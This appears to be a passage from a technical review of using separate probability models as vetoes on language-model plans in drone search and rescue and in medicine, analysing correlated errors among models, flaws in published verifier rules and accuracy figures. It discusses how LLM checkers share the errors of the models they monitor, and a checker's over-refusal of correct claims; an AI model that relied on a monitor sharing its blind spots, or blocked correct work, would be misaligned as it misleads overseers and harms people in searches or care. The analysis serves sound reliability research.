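Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming independent failures. They pair a complex main system with a second one that is simple enough to have no faults at all. Let p be the probability that the main system fails on a random case, and q the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one case. Both can fail only if the main system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

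probability that both fail ≤ p × q

The multiplication is valid because whether the simple system is perfect does not change from case to case, so it cannot be correlated with how hard a case is.

Suppose a planner proposes an area beyond the person's reach for 2% of clues, and the builder is 95% sure that a monitor for this error is perfect. The chance that such a plan gets past the monitor is then at most 0.1%. However, the two estimates may share a flaw, for instance if the builder has misunderstood the task. Littlewood and Rushby add the probability of such a flaw to the limit, so a probability of 0.5% would raise the limit to about 0.6%.

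A probability model such as pSAR cannot qualify as a whole. It is certain to rank some areas wrongly over enough searches, so q is close to 1 and the formula gives no benefit. But a separate rule for one part of its task could qualify. The rule would reject any area farther in a straight line from the last known point than the person could walk in the time available, even at a generous top speed. At 5 km/h, a toddler would cover about 0.8 km in ten minutes, so the rule would reject a stream 3 km away. It needs only a few lines of code, so a builder could check it completely.

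The rule would be perfect only if its inputs were correct. If somebody records the last sighting as earlier than it was, the rule can pass an area that the child could not have reached. If she got a lift in a car, the rule can produce a false veto, which this limit does not cover. Most bad plans also concern areas within walking distance, where the builder still needs the probability model and a measured miss rate.

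### Shared errors among language models

Language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. A builder could just as easily ask a second language model to write the domain model's probabilities. Whether that gives an independent check depends on how often language models make the same mistakes.

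Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to make similar errors when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces.

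Newer models still fail on the same cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), but a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. A team that adds a second checker should therefore count the cases in which the planner and both checkers fail together, because pairwise figures can understate them.

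The difficulty of the questions explains only a little of this overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli then grouped the items into three levels of disagreement among the people and shuffled each model's errors within each group. The correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people accounts for only a small part of the 0.39. Some items may be hard for language models but easy for people, which would itself be a shared weakness.

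Using a model from another company reduces shared mistakes only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, errors had an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family, and with another method it was no lower for different families. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing the actual pair is much more informative than knowing who made the models.

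The closest evidence on probabilities comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation can be mechanical, because two forecasters who both say 50% have the same error whatever the outcome. Even so, a builder should assume that a language model's estimates share the planner's errors until a test shows otherwise.

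Asking the same model repeatedly can expose an unstable estimate, but it cannot show that a stable one is correct. In one test in *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a small model gave the same answer all eight times on each of 746 medical questions, and it was wrong on 100 of them.

All these studies compare language models with one another. They do not show how much a language model's errors overlap with those of a map built from past searches, so a builder has to measure that overlap directly.

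### A test for shared failures

The test needs past searches with known outcomes that neither the planner nor the domain model has used. The builder runs the planner on each search, judges its plan by a standard from outside both models, and records what the gate does. Here are invented results for 400 searches:

| | Gate accepts | Gate stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner right | 306 | 34 | 340 |
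| Planner wrong | 27 | 33 | 60 |

The most important figure is the miss rate given a planner error, which is 27/60, or 45%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval is 32% to 58%.

For each search, the builder then gives the gate one bad plan that did not come from the planner, such as a wrong area at a similar distance from the last known point. Suppose the gate passes 80 of these 400 plans, or 20%. If its failures were unrelated to the planner's, it should have passed about 12 of the planner's 60 bad plans instead of 27.

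A planner that is wrong 5% of the time needs about 1,200 searches to produce 60 errors. Even if the gate stopped all 60, its true miss rate could be as high as 6%. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

When both checkers are language models, Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some of the errors they share without knowing the outcomes. The builder asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "the child went upstream" and "the child went downstream" when she must have done one or the other. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose in 100 pairs both models accept the false claim ten times, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test detects those six,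 but the other four look like correct answers. The test cannot detect errors in a probability map, because the map's probabilities for opposite claims add up to 1 and so never contradict each other.

To find out whether difficulty explains an overlap, the builder can adapt Kohli's shuffling method. The builder groups the searches by elapsed time, terrain and type of person. Within each group, the builder shuffles the record of which searches the gate failed on by passing the added bad plan, then counts how often those failures coincide with planner errors. If the shuffled records overlap about as much as the real one, difficulty is enough to explain the overlap. If the real overlap is much larger, the builder should look for a shared input, a shared source or feedback from the planner.

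Deliberate corruption can tell these apart:

| Suspected cause | What to corrupt | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input | Last known point, time of sighting, clue position or terrain labels | Corrupting it for both, and for the planner only |
| Shared source | One statement about how lost people behave | Changing it in both the prompt and the probabilities, and in the prompt only |
| Feedback from the planner | The relevance rating of a clue known to be irrelevant | A map that the rating can update, and one that it cannot |

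Suppose a builder takes 100 searches in which the planner was right and moves the last known point by 3 km for both the planner and the gate. The planner then goes wrong in 70 of them, and the gate accepts 56 of the bad plans. When the gate gets the correct point instead, it accepts 14 of the same 70 plans. The shared input therefore causes 42 of the 56 undetected errors.

These figures measure how much damage a wrong input does, but not how often one occurs. If 5% of real searches start from a point that is wrong by this much, about 2.8% of all searches would end in an undetected error. Giving the gate a separately confirmed location would reduce that to 0.7% without changing the planner or the map.

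## Evidence from search and rescue

The direct evidence on probability vetoes in search and rescue comes from two experiments published in 2026. One ran pSAR's gate on plans from a real language model but did not record which plans were right. The other compared simulated agents' predictions with the outcomes of real searches. Neither measured whether the planner and the checker failed on the same cases.

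### What pSAR's gate accepted

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues wrote ten vignettes, each describing a search at the moment a drone finds a clue. The vignettes are set in five places in the United States where people had gone missing, two in each place. One follows a news report, with added details such as clothing and weather, and the other is hypothetical. The team members who wrote the vignettes had not worked on the planner or on pSAR.

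Each vignette has seven variants: the original, one with a blurred or damaged clue, one with an irrelevant clue, one with different drone or mission settings, one with different weather, and two with the clue far from the last known point. The team also set the time since the last sighting to 10, 20, 40, 60 or 90 minutes. When the gate used the map as it stood before the clue, it decided as follows (the first row adds up to 101% because of rounding):

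| | Accepted | Sent to review | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue in the expected area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote clue | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The gate rejected plans for remote clues about nine times as often as plans for closer ones. It rejected plans mainly because of the distance from the last known point, the elapsed time, and barriers such as rivers and cliffs. These results show that the gate responds to geography as its designers intended, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it catches a planner's mistakes.

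The planner chooses from a list of areas within about ten map cells of the clue, so a plan's score depended mostly on where the researchers had put the clue. Picking at random from the same list might have produced similar percentages, but nobody ran that comparison.

The planner's only recorded mistakes were dismissing three relevant clues, and those clues also never reached the gate. The planner dismissed every irrelevant clue too, so the gate judged only plans that followed clues the researchers considered relevant. Some of those plans may have named a poor area, but the team did not score them. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues conclude that their approach can detect flawed or unsafe decisions, but the experiment shows only that it can refuse decisions.

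The results for clues in the expected area could be evidence against the gate. In the original Washington vignette, the coordinates put the red mittens about 90 metres from the girl's last known point, three hours after the last sighting, so searching near them seems sensible. If all the plans in that row were equally sensible, the gate stopped nearly half of the good plans it checked.

The number of tests is also hard to match to the design. The team reports 360 tests, 240 with clues in the expected area and 120 with remote clues. Ten vignettes with seven variants and five elapsed times would make 350 tests. Leaving out the variant with irrelevant clues, which produced no plans, would make 300. The remaining six variants would make 360 if there were six elapsed times. The sixth may be the vignette's own elapsed time, such as the three hours in the Washington vignette.

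The tests often repeat one another, which matters more than their exact total. The stage of the planner that chooses areas doesn't receive the elapsed time, so changing that time mostly made pSAR score the same plan again. The experiment covers ten scenarios in five landscapes, so it provides far less evidence than 360 independent tests would.

The reported results also average over elapsed times, but the right decision may be to reject a remote clue after ten minutes and accept it after 90. The Colorado search region covers only about one square kilometre, and a hiker could cross it in half an hour, so some of the 26% of remote plans that the gate accepted may have been good. Builders would most want separate results for each elapsed time, which would show whether the gate accepts more remote plans as the person's possible range grows.

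### When a real clue is in an unlikely place

The 44% rejection rate could be a success or a failure, depending on how the clues got where they were found. In the example of the missing toddler and the mittens beside the stream, rejecting the plan avoids a wasted search if another child dropped the mittens, but it stops searchers from following the best lead in the case if somebody drove her there. The researchers could not resolve this broken-leg problem with the vignettes because they did not score plans against a true location for the missing person.

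How much a found item raises the chance that the girl is nearby depends on how much more likely the item is to turn up if she is there than if she isn't. Suppose the chance that she is beside the stream is 0.1% before the discovery, and matching mittens are 100 times as likely to turn up there if she is nearby. Finding them raises the chance to about 9%. Finding a plain grey glove that is only five times as likely would raise it to about 0.5%.

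The girl is probably not on the bank in either case, but that alone doesn't justify rejecting the plan. Suppose searching the bank takes six minutes because the drone is already above the stream, while searching woods with a 50% chance of containing her takes three hours. If the drone is equally good at detecting her in either place, searching the woods covers about 17 percentage points of probability per hour. Searching the bank covers 90 per hour with the mittens and 5 with the glove, so rejecting the plan is correct only for the glove.

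Without a map update, pSAR gives both plans the same score because the score depends only on location. Updating the map lets the clue affect the score. When Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues updated the map before checking the plan, more plans passed the gate in both groups. Most of the remaining refusals involved clues in places that, according to pSAR, the person was unlikely to have reached in the time available, so the update weakens the walking-time limit but does not remove it.

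The team recommends updating the map because higher approval rates could let the drones act more autonomously. But a more lenient gate would also raise approval rates. An update corrects false vetoes if the clue belongs to the missing person, but otherwise it makes the gate miss errors. The experiment tested only clues that the researchers considered relevant, where an update is most likely to help. The team adds that its separate check on time and battery use might send some of the newly approved plans to an operator, but the experiment did not include that check.

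A better test would give every vignette a hidden history. In some, the girl would have walked to the clue, in others somebody would have driven her, and in others the matching mittens would belong to another child. The evaluator could then count false vetoes and missed errors with and without the update. The totals would still depend on how often each history occurs in real searches, so the evaluator should report results for each history separately. The test should also include the planner reviewing its own plans, a comparison the team has not run. It should include a simple straight-line distance rule too, since distance and time explain so many of pSAR's refusals.

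### A verifier built on past incidents

*Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support* (Tan, Kurfess and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier built from about 12,000 records in the International Search and Rescue Incident Database. Two of the paper's five authors work in search and rescue for county sheriffs in California. The verifier checks two kinds of claim: the type of terrain where searchers will find the person, and the person's condition, such as well, injured or dead. It doesn't check particular places, so it could flag "mountains" but not the choice of one valley over another.

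The domain model is a set of frequency tables. To get the probability that a lost hiker is in forest, the verifier divides the number of hikers found in forest by the number of hikers in the table. Tan and colleagues kept only groups with at least 30 cases, which left 37 categories of person. Another set of tables gives the person's condition for each of 39 combinations of category and type of situation.

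Thirty cases is a small sample for a gate with a 15% threshold. If searchers found four of 30 people in a category near water, the table gives 13%, which is low enough to count as an anomaly. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 31%, so the true rate could easily be above the threshold.

The terrain tables also leave out where the search takes place. In the paper's main example, a 72-year-old with dementia is missing from a rural care home, and an agent predicts mountainous terrain. The probability of that in the records is 8%, based on 1,247 cases. But suppose one in ten searches for people with dementia takes place in the mountains, and 80% of the people in those searches turn up in mountainous terrain. Those searches alone would produce the overall rate of 8%. If the care home were in the mountains, the verifier would then treat the most likely answer as an anomaly. The combined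 tables cannot correct this because they cover only the person's condition.

### Running the published rule

The gate compares the historical rate, p, with the agent's stated confidence, c. It looks for two kinds of anomaly and gives each a severity:

- if p is below 0.15, severity = 1 − p/0.15;
- otherwise, if c − p is above 0.40, severity = (c − p)/0.40.

It then applies these rules in order:

- if the tables have no entry for the claim, return "candidate", meaning plausible but uncertain;
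- if the severity is at least 0.7, reject;
- if p is at least 0.70 and there is no anomaly, accept;
- if p is at least 0.50, flag the claim for review;
- otherwise, return "candidate".

In the dementia example, p is 0.08 and c is 0.85. The severity is 1 − 0.08/0.15, or 0.47, which is too low to reject the plan. Since p is also below 0.50, the algorithm returns "candidate", but Tan and colleagues report "flag".

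The formula for overconfidence has a more serious problem. The gate uses it only when c − p is above 0.40, and then divides that difference by 0.40, so the severity is always above 1. Every overconfident claim therefore exceeds the rejection threshold of 0.7, and the gate can never send one to a person instead. At a stated confidence of 0.85, the published rule gives these decisions:

| Historical rate | Decision |
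|---|---|
| 4.5% or less | Reject |
| Above 4.5% but below 15% | Candidate |
| 15% to just under 45% | Reject |
| 45% to just under 50% | Candidate |
| 50% to just under 70% | Flag |
| 70% or more | Accept |

The gate would reject an outcome that happened in 40% of past cases but keep as a candidate one that happened in 8%. A builder can catch such faults before any experiment by running the gate on a grid of probabilities and confidences and checking that, at a fixed confidence, a higher historical rate never leads to a harsher decision.

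The paper contains eight worked examples. The algorithm gives the printed decision in four of them and a different one in the others:

| Claim | Stated confidence | Historical rate | Printed decision | Algorithm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with dementia is in mountains | 0.85 | 0.08 | Flag | Candidate |
| Person with dementia is well | 0.70 | 0.62 | Accept | Flag |
| Hiker is in forest | 0.78 | 0.67 | Accept | Flag |
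| Hunter is injured | 0.72 | 0.23 | Flag | Reject |

The hunter really was injured, so in that case the published rule would have rejected a correct claim.

The algorithm also conflicts with the main experiment. Tan and colleagues report that anomaly detection raised the accuracy of accepted claims from 65.3% to 71.0%, but under the published rule, anomaly detection cannot affect which claims the gate accepts. An accepted claim needs a historical rate of at least 0.70, so its rate cannot be below 0.15, and it could count as overconfident only if the agent's confidence were above 1.10, which is impossible. The software that produced the results must have used a different rule or different thresholds, so a builder who copies the algorithm from the paper should not expect the same performance.

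### What the accuracy figures imply

For the main experiment, Tan and colleagues built the tables from 80% of the records and drew test scenarios from the rest. They ran 100 scenarios with two claims each, and repeated this with five random seeds. Each claim had a recorded outcome to compare with. Overall, 51.6% of the claims were correct. The verifier accepted 46.3% of them, and 71.0% of those were correct.

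Those figures, together with the reported accuracy of rejections, are enough to work out what happened to an average 1,000 claims:

| Decision | Claims | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 463 | 329 | 134 | 29% |
| Reject | 99 | 41 | 58 | 59% |
| Flag or candidate | 438 | 146 | 292 | 67% |
| All | 1,000 | 516 | 484 | 48% |

The verifier stopped 72% of the wrong claims, but also about 36% of the correct ones. This is better than accepting every claim if acting on a wrong claim is more than about half as harmful as stopping a correct one. That seems likely in a search, since a wrong claim can send a team to the wrong kind of terrain.

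The rejections are much less useful. The rejected claims were wrong 58.8% of the time, but a checker that rejected claims at random would have been right 48.4% of the time. The claims that went to review were wrong more often than the rejected ones. On these figures, a builder should not let the verifier discard anything automatically. Sending the rejected claims to review would add 99 to a queue of 438, and a reviewer could recover the 41 correct ones.

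A simpler method was much better at identifying wrong claims. Tan and colleagues describe a retrieval baseline that accepts a claim if at least half of similar past cases support it. It accepted 70.7% of claims, of which 63.0% were correct, and 82.6% of the claims it rejected were wrong. But exactly 70.7% of claims had an entry in the tables, so the baseline may have accepted every claim it could look up, whatever its historical rate, and rejected the rest.

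If so, a missing entry was the best warning sign in the experiment, and the verifier sent claims without entries to review as candidates. This would explain why the reviewed claims were wrong so often. Missing entries could mark unusual cases in which the agents do badly. They could also come from mismatched labels. If an agent predicts "woodland" and the records use only "forest", the claim has no entry and can never match the recorded outcome. Tan and colleagues attribute the gaps to categories of person missing from the tables. A builder should check a sample of these claims by hand before treating a missing entry as evidence of an error.

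The gain from anomaly detection is also less certain than the overall gain. Without anomaly detection, the verifier accepted 54.5% of claims at 65.3% accuracy. Adding it raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and, per 1,000 claims, stopped about 55 more wrong claims and 27 more correct ones. But accuracy varied between runs with standard deviations of about five points, nearly as large as this gain. The 19.4-point improvement over accepting every claim is much larger than this variation.

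Tan and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81.3% for anomaly detection. They define an anomaly as a prediction that deviates from historical probabilities. The detector is designed to find these deviations, so a high score doesn't show that it finds incorrect predictions.

Elsewhere in the paper, another table of decisions gives quite different results:

| | Main experiment | Decision distribution |
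|---|---|---|
| Accept | 46.3% | 43.8% |
| Flag | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| Candidate | 29.3% | 14.2% |
| Reject | 9.9% | 33.0% |

The second column comes from 400 claims. At a reject rate of 9.9%, the verifier would have rejected about 40 of them, but it rejected 132. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the system or different mixtures of claims. An operator would review about 44% of claims under one set of results and 23% under the other.

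The greatest limitation is that the agents' outputs were simulated. Tan and colleagues describe two GPT-4 agents, but state that they simulated the outputs to separate the verifier's contribution from the quality of the agents. The 51.6% starting accuracy therefore may not apply to any real planner, and neither may the finding that the agents' own confidence was almost useless because it stayed mostly between 0.75 and 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. A simulation also cannot show how often a real language model and the incident records are wrong about the same people.

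Even with real agents, 71% accuracy would not show that the planner contributes anything. Under the published rule, every accepted claim has a historical rate of at least 70%. If the tables are calibrated, always predicting the most common outcome in those categories would be right at least 70% of the time without a language model. The experiment should compare the accuracy of the accepted claims with their average historical rate. A clearly higher accuracy with real agents would show that the agents add information. Tan and colleagues discuss a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome, but give no results for it.

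### Newer planners

Both experiments used or imitated models of the GPT-4 generation, which are now several generations old. A newer planner may make fewer mistakes, in which case a larger share of the same gate's vetoes would be false, as the base-rate calculation showed.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling*, provide the strongest reason to test a domain model against a current planner before giving the domain model a veto. They simulated ten drones searching a 7 km by 7 km area for five missing hikers in three groups. DeepSeek V4 Pro assigned priorities to map cells, and an ordinary optimisation program then sent drones to the best cells they had enough energy to search. This system found all five hikers in each of five runs, on average about 18 minutes after the first drones left.

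For comparison, the team built a Bayesian filter, a probability map based on the clues and updated for expected movement and failed searches. It found three of the five hikers in every run and never completed the search. If this filter could have vetoed DeepSeek V4 Pro's plans, it might have blocked some of the searches that found the other two. Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

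The result does not show that language models generally predict where lost people go better than probability maps do. All five runs used the same scenario and differed only in how the hikers wandered after reaching their destinations. The simulated walking speeds fell within the ranges in the model's prompt, and the family with a young child walked to a pond, which matched a hint about people seeking water. The filter's starting map also used that hint, but a different team might have built a better filter. Real hikers could behave in ways that match neither the prompt nor the map.

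The experiment also shows that a simple rule can remove impossible cells without making a model's remaining choices good. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave priority to cells that nobody could enter in 26.3% of its responses, but the optimisation program filtered out these errors, so they did no harm. Qwen Plus made them in 50.0% of its responses and still found everyone in all five runs. Qwen Flash made them in 93.0% and found only 1.6 hikers on average with the same filter. A probability model would have to correct the poor choices that the filter left in place.

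Judging a planner only by its opening plan can also be misleading. In one run, the ten cells Qwen3 Max ranked highest at the start contained none of the hikers, although several lay along the trail towards them. Qwen3 Max still completed all five searches. A test that scored only whether the first plan covered a hiker would have counted it as a failure.

Tests of newer models on real incidents are less encouraging. Aharon and colleagues had a model guess the locations of 65 missing hikers from terrain maps. Prompts that emphasised prominent features usually made the guesses worse when the hiker was not near one. GPT-5.5 classified 29 of the 65 hikers as away from such features, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified 46 that way. pSAR also raises the probability near trails, shorelines and buildings, so it could assign high probability to the same wrong places as the planner. Running both on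 these incidents would be an easy first test for shared errors. Aharon and colleagues advise that a language model's output in a search should remain subordinate to trained human judgement and established search theory.

### Field trials

There appears to be no published field trial of a probability veto in search and rescue, either in a real search or in a staged one with physical drones. In 2025, Cleland-Huang and colleagues aimed to deploy their earlier system, CAIRN, on physical drones by that autumn. They had already flown the onboard computers on two types of drone, but had tested the reasoning only in simulation, with seven profiles of lost people, 20 clues and three locations. In 2026, the same team listed tests of pSAR on physical drones as future work. Tan and colleagues also leave field tests to later studies, as do Zhang and colleagues.

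Other teams have flown physical drones with newer models, but on much easier tasks. *SkySearcher* (2026) describes a small vision-language model that runs on board a drone and suggests where to look next. The target was about 12 metres from the starting point, and a human pilot flew the drone to each suggested viewpoint. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) reports flights of up to 150 seconds in two indoor rooms. These tests show that a multimodal model can direct a drone towards an object, but a missing person may be kilometres away, moving and hidden by trees.

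Some related systems use probabilities without an independent check. In *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026), the language model estimates how likely each detected object is to lead to the target, and the drone searches around an object if the estimate is high enough. This threshold can stop a plan, but the estimate isn't independent because the same model interprets the scene. The system in *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* plans the search directly from a lost-person map, so there is no language model plan to veto. A field trial should compare against such a system, because a veto is worth its added complexity only if the language model planner and the map together do better than the map alone.

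Computing time should not prevent a trial. In the vignette experiment, the planner took 12 seconds per clue on average, and pSAR took from three seconds for a region of about one square kilometre to one minute for a region of 66 square kilometres. But pSAR ran on a server with 26 processors. A team in a remote valley would need comparable equipment at its base or a reliable connection to such a server, and the trial should record what the drones do when that connection fails.

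## Evidence from medicine

Doctors have used risk scores and diagnostic programs for decades, but there appears to be no published study in which researchers used one to veto a language model's recommendations and counted both the false vetoes and the missed errors. The two closest tests concern insulin and sepsis, and both omit part of that count. All the other medical evidence is indirect.

### The nearest tests

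*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) trained two small language models to set insulin pump doses. Insulin keeps lowering blood glucose for hours, so a second dose too soon after the first can cause a dangerous low. A safety layer estimates how much insulin is still active and cuts any dose that would take the total above the patient's limit. It also cancels all extra insulin when glucose is low and falling fast.

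The tests used 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated adolescents, each over 100 simulated days. A failure was a glucose level below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

| Controller | Failures, adults | Failures, adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Better language model, with the safety layer | 1.60% | 1.48% |
| The reinforcement learning program that trained it | 2.79% | 4.93% |
| Preset doses, with meals announced in advance | 0.35% | 0.00% |

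Sarkar credits the improvement over the reinforcement learning program to the language model, whose coarser outputs may smooth out extreme doses. The safety layer could explain the improvement equally well, because Sarkar describes the other program as standalone, so it apparently ran without the layer. The paper gives no results without the layer and doesn't report how many doses the layer changed. The failure rate also combines the two kinds of error. A glucose level below 40 suggests that the layer allowed too much insulin, while a level above 600 may mean that it withheld too much.

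Studies of two insulin controllers that don't use language models suggest how to improve such a test. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* records how often its safety layer changes a dose and by how much, and warns that keeping doses within fixed limits does not guarantee safe glucose levels. The controller in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* simulates glucose 30 minutes ahead, but only once its prediction error is below 15 mg/dL. A builder could set a similar error limit for any domain model.

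*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on clinicians' past decisions in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the model assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The system draws several candidates from these probabilities, and a separately trained model of long-term outcomes chooses among them. On held-out intensive care records, the chosen treatments had an estimated value 0.214 higher than the clinicians' own (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). This difference is measured on the researchers' reward scale, not in survival, and the system's choices were not used to treat patients.

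The outcome model ranks treatments but cannot reject all of them. If the language model gives the best treatment a 10% probability and the system draws eight candidates, the best treatment is missing from them 43% of the time. Both models also use the same measurements, so a wrong laboratory result would distort the output of both.

*CLIN-LLM* (2025) removes suggestions using antibiotic rules and a drug-interaction database. It made 67% fewer unsafe antibiotic suggestions than GPT-5, but its filter was applied to a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

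A checker with a high catch rate can still be a poor gate. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a GPT-4o checker of cancer treatment advice recognised 98% of unsupported recommendations and received an overall safety score of 90.1. But it misclassified all 60 partially supported recommendations, calling 29 unsupported and 31 fully supported. *OpenMTB-Audit* counts all 60 as "over-refusal", although the checker was too strict with the 29 and too lenient with the 31.

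How a system handles uncertain verdicts also affects how many unsupported claims it catches. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) tested a diabetes screening system's language model checker on 20 supported and 20 unsupported claims. The checker passed all the supported claims and four of the unsupported ones. It had labeled three of those four "uncertain", which the system treats as a pass. Sending uncertain claims to a person would have caught 19 of the 20 unsupported claims, though it might also have delayed some supported ones.

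### What DXplain caught and what it missed

DXplain is a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and ranks them by how well they explain a patient's findings. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. Each system produced 25 possible diagnoses per case.

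With laboratory results, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 26 cases (72%), GPT-4 in 23 (64%) and Gemini in 21 (58%). Without those results, the counts were 20, 15 and 14, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

For a veto, the overlap matters more than the totals. Here are the cases in which each system listed the right diagnosis for at least one version of the case:

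| Who listed the right diagnosis | DXplain and GPT-4 | DXplain and Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 18 |
| Only the language model | 4 | 4 |
| Only DXplain | 7 | 9 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |

DXplain caught 7 of the 12 cases GPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 Gemini missed, while each language model caught 4 of the 9 cases DXplain missed. If DXplain and GPT-4 had missed cases independently, both would have missed about three of the same cases instead of five, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

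DXplain can list a right diagnosis that the language model missed and still fail to veto the model's wrong one, because a list of 25 has room for both. The study did not record whether DXplain also listed the wrong diagnoses, so its data can't be used to calculate how often a veto would miss an error. A veto on every diagnosis absent from DXplain's list would have blocked 4 of the 24 right diagnoses on GPT-4's lists, a false veto rate of 17% (95% confidence interval 5% to 37%).

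The overlap is better evidence for using DXplain to add diagnoses than to veto them. Between them, DXplain and GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 31 of 36 cases, although a doctor would have had up to 50 possibilities to consider. Feldman and colleagues suggest asking the language model to reconsider when DXplain lists a diagnosis that the model left out.

DXplain also relied on six physicians to mark the findings in the case descriptions and two of the researchers to translate them into its vocabulary. Feldman and colleagues report early work on using a language model for this work. If the planner did it, a misread finding could cause errors in both the plan and the check.

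Newer language models make different mistakes. Mass General Brigham researchers tested 21 of them on 29 published cases, presented in stages. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. All of them named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed to give an appropriate list of possibilities more than 80% of the time. The cases came from the MSD Manual, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*. The models may have seen the manual in training, so the results are not comparable with the DXplain study's.

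With a planner this accurate, a gate that still stopped a sixth of the correct final diagnoses would block more correct diagnoses than wrong ones, as in the earlier base-rate examples. A diagnostic veto is therefore more promising early in a case, when language models do badly, but the domain model also has little information at that stage.

Treatment may be a better target for a veto. In *RealICU* (2026), an intensive care agent using GPT-5.4 recommended far more of the right actions than a simpler retrieval system, but its rate of harmful recommendations was about twice as high (0.473 versus 0.234). Such agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full treatment before ruling out reasons against it.

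### Letting the Bayesian model make the diagnosis

MoBayes, a system that Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) describe in *MOBAYES*, takes the diagnosis away from the language model altogether. A Bayesian engine keeps a probability for every disease in its tables and works through a consultation as follows:

1. It chooses the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.
2. The language model puts the question into words for the patient.
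3. A simple pattern matcher, or the language model if the answer is unclear, converts the reply into a value and a confidence level.
4. The engine updates its probabilities and, after a minimum number of questions, gives a diagnosis if one disease has reached a threshold. If it runs out of questions first, it abstains.

The engine gives a hesitant answer less weight than a definite one. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and fever occurs in 90% of patients with the first and 30% with the second. A definite "yes" raises the probability of the first disease from 50% to 75%. If the patient only thinks there was a fever, the engine mixes each likelihood with a neutral value. If that value is 0.5 and gets half the weight, the likelihoods become 0.7 and 0.4, and the probability of the first disease rises only to 64%.

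Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on simulated patients. The counts below follow from their percentages for MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone, with 50 patients in each test:

| Test | MoBayes: diagnosed, right | Gemini 3.1 Pro: diagnosed, right |
|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, first patient simulator | 48, 39 | 48, 30 |
| DDXPlus, second patient simulator | 48, 40 | 41, 30 |
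| AgentClinic | 48, 38 | 47, 33 |

On the first test, both systems had 96% coverage, but MoBayes made half as many wrong diagnoses. Raising its threshold makes it abstain more often and make fewer errors. When simulated patients were distrustful, dazed, verbose or overanxious, GPT-5.4's combined score for accuracy and coverage fell sharply, while MoBayes's score hardly changed.

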